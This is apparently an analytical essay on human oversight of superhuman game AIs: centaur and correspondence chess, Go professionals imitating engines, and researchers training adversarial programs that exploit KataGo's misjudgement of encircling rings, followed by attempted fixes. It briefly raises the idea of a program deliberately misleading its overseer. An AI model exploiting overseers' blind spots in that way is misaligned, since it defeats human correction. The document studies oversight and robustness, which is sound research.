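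The queen sacrifice could be used to test what the players learned. It works when Black's pawn is on h6 but fails when the pawn is on h7. An examiner could show the players both positions, along with similar pairs, and ask where the sacrifice is sound. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero tends to give up its queen would approve of the sacrifice in both positions. A player who rejected it only with the pawn on h7 would have learned something an overseer could use.

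Press and Golubev used a similar contrast to test explanations. They asked language models to name a feature of the position, such as a trapped bishop or an advanced pawn, that explained why one move was better than another. The feature had to be present in positions that followed the better move and absent from those that followed the worse one. They then added positions in which a player had started with the better move but later thrown away the advantage. These looked very similar to the good positions, so a superficial feature would usually appear in them too.

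Most explanations failed. The score for each feature was its accuracy on whichever of the three groups of positions it handled worst. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when Press and Golubev just asked it for explanations. One of its features was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the good positions but also of every similar position where the advantage had disappeared. Its score rose to 29.6% when Press and Golubev had it build a collection of general features, each checked against 200,000 positions, and choose from those.

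They also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players and asked which better explained why one side had the advantage. The players preferred the new method's explanation in about 60% of 232 responses, though with so few players the true figure could be from 49% to 71%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. So even strong players often disagree about which explanation is better, and an explanation that one of them prefers may still describe a feature that is just as present when the advantage is gone.

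## Do strong players still catch mistakes by chess engines?

Some chess competitions let players use engines, so they test error detection more directly than the grandmaster study did. A person who can tell when an engine is wrong should score better with the engine than it does alone. The test is still indirect, because a team may also win through faster hardware or better opening preparation.

### Freestyle chess

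In freestyle chess, players may consult any engine, database or colleague during the game. A team of people and engines is often called a centaur. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Engines could also enter without human help, so centaurs could be compared with engines playing alone.

The centaurs did very well in the first tournament. Two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, went out before the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports. Grandmasters with engine help eliminated most of the other entries that relied mainly on computers. With four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. However, the tournament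 was won by the team ZackS, whose members, Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton, were "modestly rated amateurs from New England", according to the introduction to their own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, so they can't have won by judging positions better than grandmasters do.

Luck can decide the results of a few games, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined the moves as well. For the first version of *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse games from the freestyle tournaments and games between computers playing alone. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a 2015 blog post about his research, reports that the centaurs made better moves than the computers playing alone. Rybka 3 was a reasonable standard for judging the moves because it came out in August 2008 and was probably newer than most of the engines the players had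 used.

According to the post, weak players could help strong programs partly by choosing between two programs when they disagreed. The post also describes a puzzle in which a person catches a program's error without understanding the position. Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, and she doesn't know which. She can't judge positions herself, but she can make the program play both sides of a game to the end. For simplicity, the puzzle has no draws.

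1. Alice makes the program's recommended move and has it play out the rest of the game against itself. If her side wins, she keeps the move.
2. If her side loses, she tries the other legal moves in the same way and switches to one that wins.
3. If every move loses, she keeps the original recommendation.

If the program misplays only one position and that position is on the board, it plays every later position correctly, so the bad move loses in the trial game and a good one wins. Real engines have more than one weakness, and the post does not fully solve the case of two unrelated errors. A program that misled Alice on purpose would be even harder to correct.

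The centaurs' advantage later became less clear. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first among 112 participants in the main stage of the sixth tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Human-led teams could still win several years later. The Freestyle Battle 2014 had 30 players from freestyle, correspondence and pure computer chess (Nickel, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The Englishman Anson Williams and his helpers won it by one point (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

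One game from that event involved something close to failure anticipation. Alvin Alcala, who finished second, was due to play an automated engine. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* explains that he considered predictability a weakness of engines and prepared accordingly, choosing a third move that he thought gave him better winning chances against an engine. He won. This is only one game, but he had prepared for a kind of position before the engine made its mistakes in it.

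Much more ordinary errors decided other freestyle games. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists at least three games in which someone entered the wrong move, one affected by an engine bug, and one in which a player short of time resigned after wrongly assuming they had blundered. When one point decides a tournament, such accidents can matter as much as anyone's ability to judge an engine's move.

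By 2015, *Playing Chess With the Devil* would say only that centaurs had been better than computers alone "at least until recently".

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, and nobody competes seriously without one. If people could regularly find mistakes that engines miss, some should be able to beat opponents who rely too heavily on their engines.

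Wins have nearly disappeared from the world championship finals of correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. The later results below come from ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*, with dates from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) and more recent reports.

| Final | Dates | The champion's wins in 16 games |
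|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1 for each of ten joint champions |

Even the last two rows overstate how often anyone outplayed an opponent. Jon Edwards won the 32nd final on tiebreak with two wins. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one came from a blunder that must have been a clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The full results show four decisive games among the 120 that didn't involve that player. One was Edwards's win from the blunder, and The Spectator counts only one of the other three as an ordinary win. In that game, Sergey Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop and later let his opponent promote a pawn while he attacked the king. The moves don't show whether Osipov or his engine found this plan first.

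*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who won those games had drawn all their others, and they shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024. By late August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

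Draws are almost as common elsewhere, making up around 98% of games in many tournaments, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). The article also describes a trial scoring system that gives unequal points for a draw when one side has more material. Another experiment starts games from unbalanced openings, as computer championships do. One of its players wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that they were glad to be in a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws. Such openings produce more wins, but a player may win because of the starting position rather than because they caught an error.

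### What a champion says he adds

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards gives the most detailed defence of the human role. He had two powerful servers but denies that the best computers simply won. In his view, engines calculate short sequences extremely well but plan poorly over the long term, especially when the pawns are fixed. He therefore looks for plans in old games with similar pawn structures and uses engines to test them.

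Edwards's best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, he moved a bishop to d3. Engines and strong players had rejected the move because Black can then trap a white knight on the edge of the board. But at the end of that sequence, White can sacrifice the bishop by capturing the pawn on h7, beside Black's king, and win by force.

Edwards says the engine rejected the bishop sacrifice for days. When he gave it the position after the sacrifice, it found that White was winning. He suspects that engines stop examining a line closely once it looks lost. He had good reason to try the sacrifice, since he had written a book about it.

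Edwards helped to expose the engine's mistake by choosing a rejected line that deserved another look, and the engine then confirmed that the line worked. Choosing a line to examine and confirming that it works are separate skills. A bad choice would only have wasted time, so he could make many wrong guesses. If he had needed to overrule the engine without that confirmation, each wrong guess could have lost him a game.

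Edwards's game against Osipov in the 32nd final gives much weaker evidence of an engine error. For long stretches, the engine gave more than ten possible moves the same score and offered no plan. Edwards planned to force a black pawn down the board and then break through on the other side. He ran the engine for five days or more on each move but made most of the decisions himself. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

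Edwards believes he missed a win. He may be right, but a draw is also the expected result if the engine was right that none of the moves gave White a decisive advantage. Edwards knew which moves fitted together into a plan, which the engine didn't show him. That helped him choose among equally rated moves, but it didn't establish that the ratings were wrong.

He was less optimistic in another 2023 article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He places the Lobanov game in the period before neural networks transformed engines, and writes that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in fixed positions, as in the Osipov game.

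### Why a search can misjudge a fortress

A fortress is a position in which the side with less material can hold a draw however the opponent plays. In the invented example below, capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's. K is a king, B is a bishop and P is a pawn.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | | | | | | |
| 7 | | | | | k | | | |
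| 6 | | p | | p | | p | | p |
| 5 | p | P | p | P | p | P | p | P |
| 4 | P | | P | | P | | P | |
| 3 | | | | B | | | | |
| 2 | | | | | K | | | |
| 1 | | | | | | | | |

White has an extra bishop, but the game is a draw for three reasons:

- Every pawn has an enemy pawn directly in front of it and nothing to capture, so no pawn can ever move.
- White's bishop moves only on light squares, and all of Black's pawns stand on dark ones, so the bishop can never attack them.
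- White's king could get past its own pawns only through b4, d4, f4 or h4, and a black pawn guards each of those squares.

Black can therefore move the king back and forth for ever.

A simple engine that counts material would put White about three pawns ahead. Searching further doesn't help much, because White still has the extra bishop at the end of every line. Either player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but an engine would have to search that far to find the draw. A person can rule out all the lines at once with the three reasons above.

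Positions in real games are rarely so clear-cut. Edwards describes one against Carlos Cruzado Duenas in which engines of the time favoured castling. Castling led to an ending with queens and bishops in which White was a pawn ahead. But the bishops moved on opposite colours, so Black could block White's progress on the dark squares, which White's bishop could not attack. Edwards saw that this ending was a draw, so he moved a rook instead and won the different ending that followed. His win supports his judgement but doesn't prove it, since his opponent may have made a later mistake.

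Some engines handled fortresses better than others. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler reviewed a 2020 match between two leading engines, Leela and Stockfish. He credited Leela, which used a neural network, with "a subtle appreciation of fortresses". He thought Stockfish, which then still used hand-written scoring rules, defended less well than usual in many of the games. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network too.

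There seems to be no published test of whether engines from 2025 and 2026 still misjudge fortresses, including the two positions above. Neural networks may recognise more of them, and endgame databases give the correct result for those with very few pieces. But neither guarantees a correct score in a crowded position unlike any the network was trained on.

### Fewer errors or less understanding?

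The disappearance of wins is good evidence that few decisive errors remain uncorrected when strong players and engines have weeks to think, but it is poor evidence about how well people understand chess. If an engine makes a losing mistake in 20 games out of 100 and its human partner catches a quarter of those mistakes, the partner saves five games. If a newer engine makes such a mistake in only one game out of 100, an equally perceptive partner saves one game in 400. Nobody could detect that contribution in a final where each person plays 16 games.

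The result of a drawn game also doesn't reveal mistakes that made a position worse without losing it. Unlike the freestyle tournaments, the correspondence finals have no engines playing alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the people contribute. Edwards dismisses the idea that anyone could draw with correspondence players just by running Stockfish on a laptop: "Were it so simple, let them prove it." It would be fairer to compare the finalists with an engine given the same hardware and time.

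The evidence that people could choose the right lines to examine is fairly strong up to the late 2010s. Amateurs did this well enough to win a freestyle tournament, and Edwards did it against Lobanov. But players seldom report how many rejected lines they re-examined without finding anything, so nobody knows how often their suspicions were right.

There is much less evidence that people can tell an engine is wrong before it confirms the error. They can when a short argument is enough to show the error, as in the locked position. In other positions, they may make the same mistakes as the engine. Soon after Edwards beat Lobanov, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and didn't play the winning bishop move.

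A direct test would use positions that older engines misjudged and much stronger ones have since corrected. An examiner could mix these with positions the older engines judged correctly, then ask strong players to mark the errors without an engine's help. If today's players did as well as those of 2005 on the same positions, their shrinking contribution would be due to better engines. The test would not show how many of a current engine's mistakes they could catch, because those may be the hardest for people to see.

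## How well do Go professionals understand the AI moves they copy?

Professional Go players train with engines but may not use them during official games, so they must rely on what they have learned. This makes Go a cleaner test of learning than correspondence chess. Researchers can also compare play before and after engines overtook people, because detailed records survive of games from long before then.

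In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Go engines usually score a position by estimating each side's chance of winning, which players call the win rate.

### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that they said almost unanimously that no human would play it. One English-language commentator said on air that he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

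People soon came to admire Move 37. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo worked by calculating probabilities until this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." DeepMind's engineers estimated that a human player would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. In ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a core member of the AlphaGo team explains that the move came from the program's search through lines of play, not from machine intuition.

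The remark that no human would play move 37 only predicts what humans would do, and it would have been just as true of a blunder. Neither that remark nor the admiration that followed shows that anyone could tell whether the move was good when AlphaGo played it. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove the move was good either, because a player can win a long game despite several weak moves.

In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that the move fell outside AlphaGo's calculations and that the program then made a series of elementary mistakes before resigning. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and collapsed only around move 87. For about eight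 moves, an overseer relying on this estimate would have thought the program was comfortably ahead.

Move 37 was harder to judge than an elementary mistake, because no short argument showed whether it was good or bad. By the fourth game, observers also had reason to assume that AlphaGo's odd moves had a purpose, because it had won the first three games. Nobody seems to have recorded what experts thought of AlphaGo's moves before the consequences appeared, so we can't calculate how often they mistook good moves for bad ones or bad moves for good ones.

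Players still face this problem. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games with a two-stone head start against KataGo, a much stronger engine than AlphaGo. He lost the first game and said that KataGo's third move had made all his preparation useless. He won the match 2–1, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Another report from 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponents are almost certain that it has a follow-up ready, so they try to avoid fighting.

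### What changed when players got the tools

To measure what professionals have learned, researchers have used an engine to score their moves, as in chess. Each move's score is the gap, in percentage points, between its win rate and that of the engine's top-rated move. If the average gap shrinks over the years, players are choosing moves that the engine rates more highly.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) applied this measure to about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The study evaluated the moves with Leela Zero, an engine that anyone could download. Players lost about 3.5 points per move on average, but a minority of bad moves pulled that figure up, and the median loss was 1.7.

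The study compared three periods. Before March 2016, players had no superhuman program to learn from. From then until October 2017, they could study the moves in AlphaGo's published games but could not run the program themselves. After that, they had Leela Zero and tools for analysing games with it. The average quality of players' moves barely changed after AlphaGo appeared, but clearly improved once players had the tools. The improvement came almost entirely in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, the move-quality curves from before AlphaGo and after the tools overlapped.

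South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, and professionals who are serving have little time or computing power for studying with engines. Those who were serving when the engines became available showed no significant improvement. After the release, other players' moves improved by 0.28 points more than theirs, with a standard error of 0.09. Between AlphaGo's debut and the release, the difference was only 0.08 points, well within the range of chance. Shin and his co-authors also checked players who had served in 2015, before there were any superhuman engines, and found no clear effect of service itself.

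They conclude that professionals learned when they could see the AI's reasoning and not just its moves. The tools show reasoning only in a loose sense. A player sees several candidate moves, the win rate for each, the sequence of moves the engine predicts next, and how much worse any other move they try would be, but no explanation of why one move is better than another.

The tools also let players get feedback on any position, including those from their own games, which they could not get from AlphaGo's published games. That much feedback might have improved their play even if they didn't understand the reasons for the engine's moves. The dates in the comparison are also less clear-cut than they seem, since another superhuman engine, Leela, was available from February 2017.

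A player can score better without knowing more. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine during an online match. Her first 50 moves lost an average of 1.0 points, compared with 2.4 in her 51 other games. Players can legally get some of the same benefit by memorising an engine's moves before a game, so researchers also had to find out how much of professionals' improvement came from memory.

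### Testing for memorisation

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. It compared the win rate of each move with that of KataGo's choice. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

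They also measured how novel each game was by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier recorded game. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game. After 2016, players left known sequences sooner, even though the growing number of recorded games made this harder every year.

New moves also became better. Before the engines, a new move lost on average about 0.61 points more than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it lost only about 0.09 points more.

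If players had only memorised the engine's choices, their other moves should not have improved. About 40% of the moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice, but that figure covers all 71 years, so a match does not prove that a player learned from an engine. Shin and colleagues removed the matching moves and found a similar improvement in the remaining 60%. This rules out exact copying of KataGo's first choice as the whole explanation. But engines suggest several good moves, and different engines may rank different moves first, so a player who had memorised KataGo's second choice, or another engine's first choice, would still count as differing from the AI.

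Shin and colleagues found that play also improved between moves 21 and 50. More than half of the games had departed from all earlier recorded sequences before move 10, and 99% had done so by move 21. Players could not have memorised the best move for a whole board they had never seen, so the improvement suggests that they could apply what they had learned to new positions. However, an early Go position consists partly of separate exchanges in the corners, and a professional can play a memorised corner sequence on a board that is new as a whole. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be memory of corner sequences.

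The most convincing test measured how well players replied when an opponent was the first to depart from the engine's preferred moves, which meant answering a move outside the memorised sequence. These replies also improved after 2016. Professionals can prepare for common deviations, since the tools show the best answer to any move they try, but they can't prepare for all of them. The improvement is therefore fairly good evidence that they can reproduce the engine's play in new cases.

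Two further tests dealt with novelty. Players left known sequences earlier even when the new move was not KataGo's first choice. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, as if they had been played just before 2016, so that human moves copied from them would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. However, 600,000 moves would cover the first 60 moves of only 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals may have seen while studying with engines.

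Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement, as Shin and colleagues conclude. It is less certain that the improvement matters much. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin and colleagues' own data show a minimal effect on human performance.

### Better openings, much the same middle game

Professionals' opening moves improved significantly after AI engines became available. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used Leela Zero to score 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 professional games between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's release in February 2017, the average move lowered the player's win rate by 2.47 points. Afterwards, that loss shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Over a player's 15 moves, the improvement adds up to roughly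 11 points of win rate against an opponent who hasn't improved, though in practice opponents were studying with the same engines.

Players also chose the engine's top move more often, and moves that cut their win rate by at least 10 percentage points became about a third less common. Practice against a computer probably doesn't explain these changes, because Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals.

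Nearly everyone had access to the engines, so Choi and colleagues compared players under 27 with older ones, expecting the younger group to use engines more. The younger players' moves improved by 0.20 points more than the older players' did. They also matched the engine's first choice more often, but only by about 3 percentage points, or half a move in every 15. Their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%.

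Those wins are important evidence because they don't depend on an engine's evaluation. If players had only learned to choose moves that Leela Zero rates highly, we wouldn't expect them to win more games. After adjusting for factors such as rank, the younger players' extra gain was 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that gain, and the rest had other causes, or at least causes that the study did not measure.

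The younger players' advantage averaged 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.05 over the first 180. The second average includes the opening, so the advantage after move 30 works out to roughly 0.02 points per move, a tenth of the advantage in the opening. This fits the earlier finding that Korean professionals showed no visible improvement after move 50.

Choi and colleagues think engines help most in the opening because players have many possible moves there and are unsure of their value. But openings also recur much more than middle games, so the gain could come from memorisation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need unfamiliar positions that are as open as the start of a game.

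### Many players, few patterns

Professionals' opening moves suggest that they copy a great deal. Over the centuries, Go players have developed standard corner sequences, called joseki, that are supposed to leave both sides with equal chances. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play began.

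| Measure | Before the engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern that became the most popular | About 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Concentration index | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |

The concentration index is the sum of the patterns' squared shares. Players choosing equally among 200 patterns would give an index of 0.005, and choosing equally among 20 would give 0.05. Most of the previously popular patterns quickly disappeared. Players also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later parts of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the patterns in advance.

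This is compatible with the finding that play became more novel, because the two studies measured different things. Players can repeat the same few patterns in one corner but combine them with moves elsewhere in ways that no earlier game had. They may therefore be copying within a corner while making their own decisions about the rest of the board.

The strongest players adopted the new patterns most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at understanding why the new patterns work, since the AI does not explain them. That may be right, but stronger players may also prepare more or copy more accurately. A better sign of understanding would be knowing when stones elsewhere on the board have made a pattern bad, which usage rates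 do not measure.

### What the players say

Some of the world's best players say they don't understand all the AI moves they imitate. Michelle Kim interviewed several of them for MIT Technology Review in February 2026. Her article also appears, almost word for word, in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*.

Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning, follows the blue spot that marks its preferred move, and rearranges the stones to work out why it chose that move. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours on this. He is nicknamed "Shintelligence" for his resemblance to the engine. According to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk (Go) League, his moves match an AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players.

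In a game of 216 moves, the average length in the earlier Korean data, Shin would make 108. About 40 of those would match the AI's choice, compared with 31 for an average player. Some of the other 68 may be just as good. These figures can't be compared directly with the 40% in the historical study, which covered only the first 60 moves of each game. They also don't measure how well Shin can predict the AI's moves, because he is playing to win and might match it more often if asked to.

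Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, had to abandon much of what she had learned before AI. She told Michelle Kim that learning from an engine is "less about rationally thinking through each move" than about developing an intuition. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can emulate AI moves but have not worked out the general principles behind them.

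These players may be able to reproduce moves that they cannot fully appreciate, since a player can have one grade of understanding without having all the lower ones. Intuition can also be a real skill. A player who has compared thousands of positions with an engine's scores may recognise a good move in a new position without being able to explain it. That would fit the improvement in players' replies to unexpected moves.

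Such an intuition may still be a poor check on the engine. Players develop it by correcting themselves whenever they differ from the engine, so it becomes more useful for winning games but less independent. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin said professionals used to replay their games together and discuss which moves had been mistakes. He said engines have made those discussions almost meaningless, because players can now see a mistake as a fall in the win rate. Players who define mistakes this way have no separate standard for judging the win rate itself.

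Engines have made people better at seeing other people's mistakes. Kim Chae-young used to find the top male players invincible, but analysing their games with AI showed her that they make mistakes too. She was checking their moves with an AI that was stronger than the players, whereas someone overseeing a superhuman system has to check the output of a system stronger than they are.

Shin told Michelle Kim that he could probably beat the AlphaGo of 2016 by targeting its weaknesses. He has not had a chance to test this claim about failure anticipation, since DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017. Even a win would not show that he could find the weaknesses of the best current engine, because he has trained with engines much stronger than AlphaGo.

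### When the engine marks the paper

The studies of professional play are good evidence that Go professionals can reproduce AI moves and apply some of what they have learned to new positions. They cover many more players and moves than the experiment with four chess grandmasters, and they measure play in serious competition. They don't test whether players can detect the AI's errors, and their scoring method cannot show this.

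As with the grandmasters' puzzles, a player who copies an engine's mistake will normally score better than one who corrects it. If players have learned some of the engines' mistakes along with their good moves, both will appear as improvement in the scores. The younger players' better results suggest that the good moves outweigh the mistakes, but not that the players can tell them apart.

Grading professionals' moves by an AI's own evaluations could miss the AI's mistakes. AlphaGo's move 79 in the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol was a mistake, but if AlphaGo had graded its moves as it played them, it would have given full marks to that move and to any professional who copied it.

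Researchers could now use stronger engines to look for copied mistakes in existing game records. They could find opening positions where the 2017 version of Leela Zero chose moves that the best current engines rate as mistakes, then count how often professionals played those moves before and after Leela Zero's release. If professionals played them more often afterwards, they probably copied the mistakes. If they adopted Leela Zero's good moves but not its bad ones, they must have had some way of telling the two apart.

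## Who found the blind spot in superhuman Go programs, and could it be repaired?

KataGo's evaluations, which researchers have used to grade millions of professional moves, are badly wrong in one kind of position. Researchers discovered this in 2022 by training a second program to beat KataGo. People then learned to exploit the weakness, and KataGo's developer has been trying to remove it since. The case therefore includes most of the steps in correcting a superhuman AI.

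### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures and removes by filling the last empty point next to it. The weakness appears when KataGo's stones form a ring around a smaller enemy group and more enemy stones surround the ring.

The invented example below uses a small 7-by-7 board. B is a black stone, W is a white stone, and KataGo plays White.

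| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | | B | B | B | B | B | |
| 6 | B | W | W | W | W | W | B |
| 5 | B | W | B | × | B | W | B |
| 4 | B | W | B | B | B | W | B |
| 3 | B | W | B | B | B | W | B |
| 2 | B | W | W | W | W | W | B |
| 1 | | B | B | B | B | B | |

The white ring touches only one empty point, marked ×. If Black moves next, Black plays there and captures all 16 stones in the ring. If White moves next, White plays there and captures the eight black stones inside, which makes the ring safe.

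A beginner can see the danger by counting empty points. On a full-size board, the ring is larger and touches more empty points at first, so a player who counts them has time to save it. KataGo often reacts too late. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture.

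They also compared the network's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 and clearly different in a few places in layer 26. This gives researchers somewhere to look, but it doesn't explain why the network misjudges the ring.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

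KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker similarly, but always against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attacker had no access to its weights.

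An attacker that starts with random moves loses every game to a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions as the attacker improved. Later they also let KataGo search further before each move.

Before the weakness involving rings, they found that KataGo passed too early when it played without searching ahead. A Go game ends when both players pass in succession. The attacker left a few stones scattered in an area that KataGo controlled, and when KataGo passed, the attacker passed too. Under the scoring rules that KataGo used, the stray stones meant that it got no points for that area. The attacker won 99.9% of these games.

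Wang and colleagues fixed this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. The researchers trained a new attacker against that version, and this attacker discovered the ring.

The new attacker also beat KataGo without the rule, even when KataGo used much more search than it needs to beat the best human players. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

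| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the true rates could be 10 to 15 percentage points higher or lower. More search clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

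Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it lost to human amateurs, including novices who played it on a public Go server. A system can therefore be far better than any person on average and still lose to an opponent that most club players would defeat.

### What people could do before and after they saw the attack

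KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. This doesn't prove that it was unpredictable, since people who study with an engine mostly look for its good moves. But professionals spent years learning from KataGo, apparently without discovering that it misjudges rings.

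People did have more general suspicions. KataGo's design already included protection against some known weaknesses of neural-network Go programs. Michael Dennis, one of Wang's colleagues, had constructed a position designed to mislead KataGo, which gave the rest of the team the idea for the project. The team also reasoned that KataGo must have weak spots, because Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly. None of these suspicions was specifically about large rings, so they don't amount to anticipating the failure.

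Once the attacker had found the weakness, people quickly learned to use it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games, then played without help from a program. On the same public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent.

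This is strong evidence of reproduction, although Pelrine reproduced the attacker's strategy, not KataGo's own play. He used the strategy to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, and other players used cyclic attacks to beat programs including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The original attacker did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The human results don't include comparable win rates for those programs, but they suggest that people had grasped a general idea they could adapt to a new opponent, while much of what the attacker had learned was specific to KataGo.

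Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people who understand the attack can easily tell novices how to avoid it. A novice who had learned this could notice that KataGo's ring was about to die even when KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99%. The novice could do this by counting the empty points next to the ring, without having to judge the rest of the board better than KataGo.

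That ability doesn't extend to KataGo's other mistakes. In an interview with Frank Lantz in August 2026, the American Go teacher Nate Morse, a strong player, described studying a game that KataGo had played against itself. He thought it had made a mistake by overlooking a clever tactical move about 50 moves later. The program's analysis showed that he was wrong. It included the move, and KataGo had chosen that line anyway as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

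### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded quickly by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games, from December 2022, in positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against an updated network, even when that network used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks, increasing its total training by about half. The attacker won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

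Tseng and colleagues examined whether more thorough defences would work. They tested three, and trained new attackers against each.

| Network under attack | KataGo-style search, visits per move | New attacker's wins | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | Gift of two stones |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Ring |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Ring |
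| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Ring |
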